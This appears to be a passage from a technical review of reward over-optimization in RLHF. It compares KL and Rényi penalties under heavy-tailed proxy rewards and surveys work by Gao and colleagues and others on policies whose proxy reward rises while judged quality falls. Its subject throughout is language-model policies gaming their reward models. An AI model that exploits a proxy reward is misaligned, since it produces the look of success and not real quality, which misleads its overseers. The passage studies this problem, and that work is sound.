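Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model they had first fine-tuned on dialogues, as the policy. They trained it with GRPO for up to 1,500 steps, using a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters for the proxy reward. They used a stronger reward model, with 1.7 billion parameters, only for evaluation. Every ten steps, they evaluated the policy on 128 held-out prompts.

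To make the tails heavier, they standardized the proxy reward $u$ and replaced it with

$$\operatorname{sign}(u)\,|u|^m, \qquad m = 1, 6, 8 \text{ or } 10.$$

This keeps the ranking of the answers but spreads the extreme scores further apart. With $m = 8$, scores of 1, 2 and 3 become 1, 256 and 6,561. If the original score has a normal tail, the new score's tail falls roughly like $e^{-t^{2/m}/2}$, a stretched exponential, which is heavy for every $m > 2$.

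Under the KL penalty with $m$ above 1, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from its base, while the judged reward rose at first and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the judged reward typically rose and levelled off. The contrast was similar in a second experiment, where training directly exploited weaknesses in a reward model.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how Rényi divergence treats large probability ratios. As an example that is not from their paper, suppose tail reweighting raises the probability of extreme outputs from $10^{-8}$ to 0.01. The KL divergence is then 0.128 nats, but the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 9.2 nats.

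However, some of the improvement may come simply from a stronger penalty, which one could check by running the KL version with larger values of $\beta$. Zhang and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 1$ for every order, but Rényi divergence of an order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence. Between two normal distributions with the same variance, the divergence of order $r$ is exactly $r$ times the KL divergence, so an order-10 penalty is ten times as strong even for an ordinary shift with no extreme outputs.

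Raising the reward to a power also changes its scale. The eighth power of a standard normal score, with its sign kept, has a standard deviation of about 1,424, and a penalty with $\beta = 1$ has little effect against rewards of that size. GRPO's usual rescaling of rewards within each group, described earlier, would correct the scale, but in the groups of four that Zhang and colleagues used, it would also limit every outlier to $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7. So it is hard to tell how much of the collapse is due to the shape of the tail rather than the scale of the rewards.

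Their numerical check on the tails has a smaller flaw. They report that the transformation multiplied the average of $e^{su}$ over the sampled rewards by about 3.2 million at $s = -0.4$, but a negative $s$ measures the lower tail, and the theorem depends on the upper one.

In a variant, they added noise from a heavy-tailed Weibull distribution to the reward and again found stable results with Rényi penalties. They list no KL run for comparison. If they drew new noise for each rating, no policy could exploit it, so this variant tests whether training stays stable under noisy ratings more than whether a policy exploits a heavy tail.

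### How close this comes to the theorem

Theorem 1 covers stretched exponentials, but these distributions have no tail index and all their moments are finite, so the experiment cannot test the results specific to power laws.

Within the range that training could sample, the difference is smaller than it sounds. The eighth power of a normally distributed score has a tail that falls about as fast as a Pareto tail with $\alpha = 1.2$ at three standard deviations of the original score, and with $\alpha = 2.1$ at four. (This comparison is another addition.) Training involved at most about 48,000 answers, and very few of them would lie beyond four standard deviations.

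A more serious mismatch is that the collapse came as the KL divergence grew, not as it vanished. A large fall in the judged reward is a sign that the policy has moved far. If the judge's scores are sub-Gaussian with $\sigma = 1$, their average cannot fall by one point unless the KL divergence is at least 0.5 nats.

The judge was also a reward model, not a person. Zhang and colleagues chose it because it agrees with human judgments better than the proxy does, but it still makes errors. A fall in its scores is good evidence that the policy was exploiting the proxy, but weaker evidence about what people would have thought of the answers.

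### Over-optimization with light tails

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) reported the rise and fall of judged reward earlier, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on its judgments, and then optimized GPT-3 policies against the smaller models.

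Besides reinforcement learning they used best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gain in judged reward closely followed

$$d\,(a - b\,d) \ \text{ for best-of-}n, \qquad d\,(a - b\ln d) \ \text{ for reinforcement learning},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$, so the decline was slower. According to these formulas, the whole gain is gone once the KL divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak for best-of-$n$, and 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. (These ratios are an addition.)

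Gao and colleagues did most of their reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty. When they added one, it did not improve the judged reward at a given KL divergence, and it acted like stopping training early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

At larger KL divergences, the proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, as one would expect from a light tail, so high proxy reward came with a large KL divergence. But Gao and colleagues remarked, two years before the theorem, that a very small, well-targeted change could substantially alter a policy's behavior within a small KL budget.

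The best-of-$n$ results could not have shown the theorem's policies. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ is about $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which grows with $n$ regardless of how the rewards are distributed. The method also uses only the ranking of the answers, so if Gao and colleagues had raised every proxy reward to an odd power, making the tail much heavier, best-of-$n$ would have picked the same answers.

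In the simplest model, the judged reward is normally distributed and the proxy adds independent noise that is either normal or tightly bounded. The judged reward should then rise steadily, so its fall means that at least one of these assumptions must be wrong. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

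Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and utility are dependent. They suggest that policies optimized for high error may produce features that people dislike. They also mention two possible explanations that involve heavy tails. A better search might still find heavy-tailed rewards in open models, or OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, might have heavy-tailed error even if open ones do not.

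Checking whether true utility falls below its starting level could help separate these explanations. If the error is independent of true utility, best-of-$n$ can never bring true utility below that level, however heavy the tail. This follows from extending the earlier argument about selection above a threshold to best-of-$n$, a step that is not in the published work. The fitted curves of Gao and colleagues do eventually go below the starting level. Where real measurements also do so, heavy-tailed error alone cannot explain the drop, and dependence between error and true utility must contribute.

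Later experiments make it unlikely that the fall occurs only because a reward model is the judge. Hsu and colleagues applied best-of-$n$ to mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where fixed rules determine whether an answer is correct. As $n$ rose to 1,024, accuracy typically improved at first and then declined while the proxy reward kept rising. A large KL divergence is also not harmful in itself. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with no KL penalty against a deliberately cautious reward model, and the policy wrote good summaries despite being far from its base.

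Aouad and colleagues also varied the reward model's training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons between answers. The highest judged gain that best-of-$n$ could reach grew roughly like the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and policies based on exponential tilting followed the same pattern. For the smallest proxy model, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well. Growth is slow under either fit; going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the square root of the logarithm by only 1.4.
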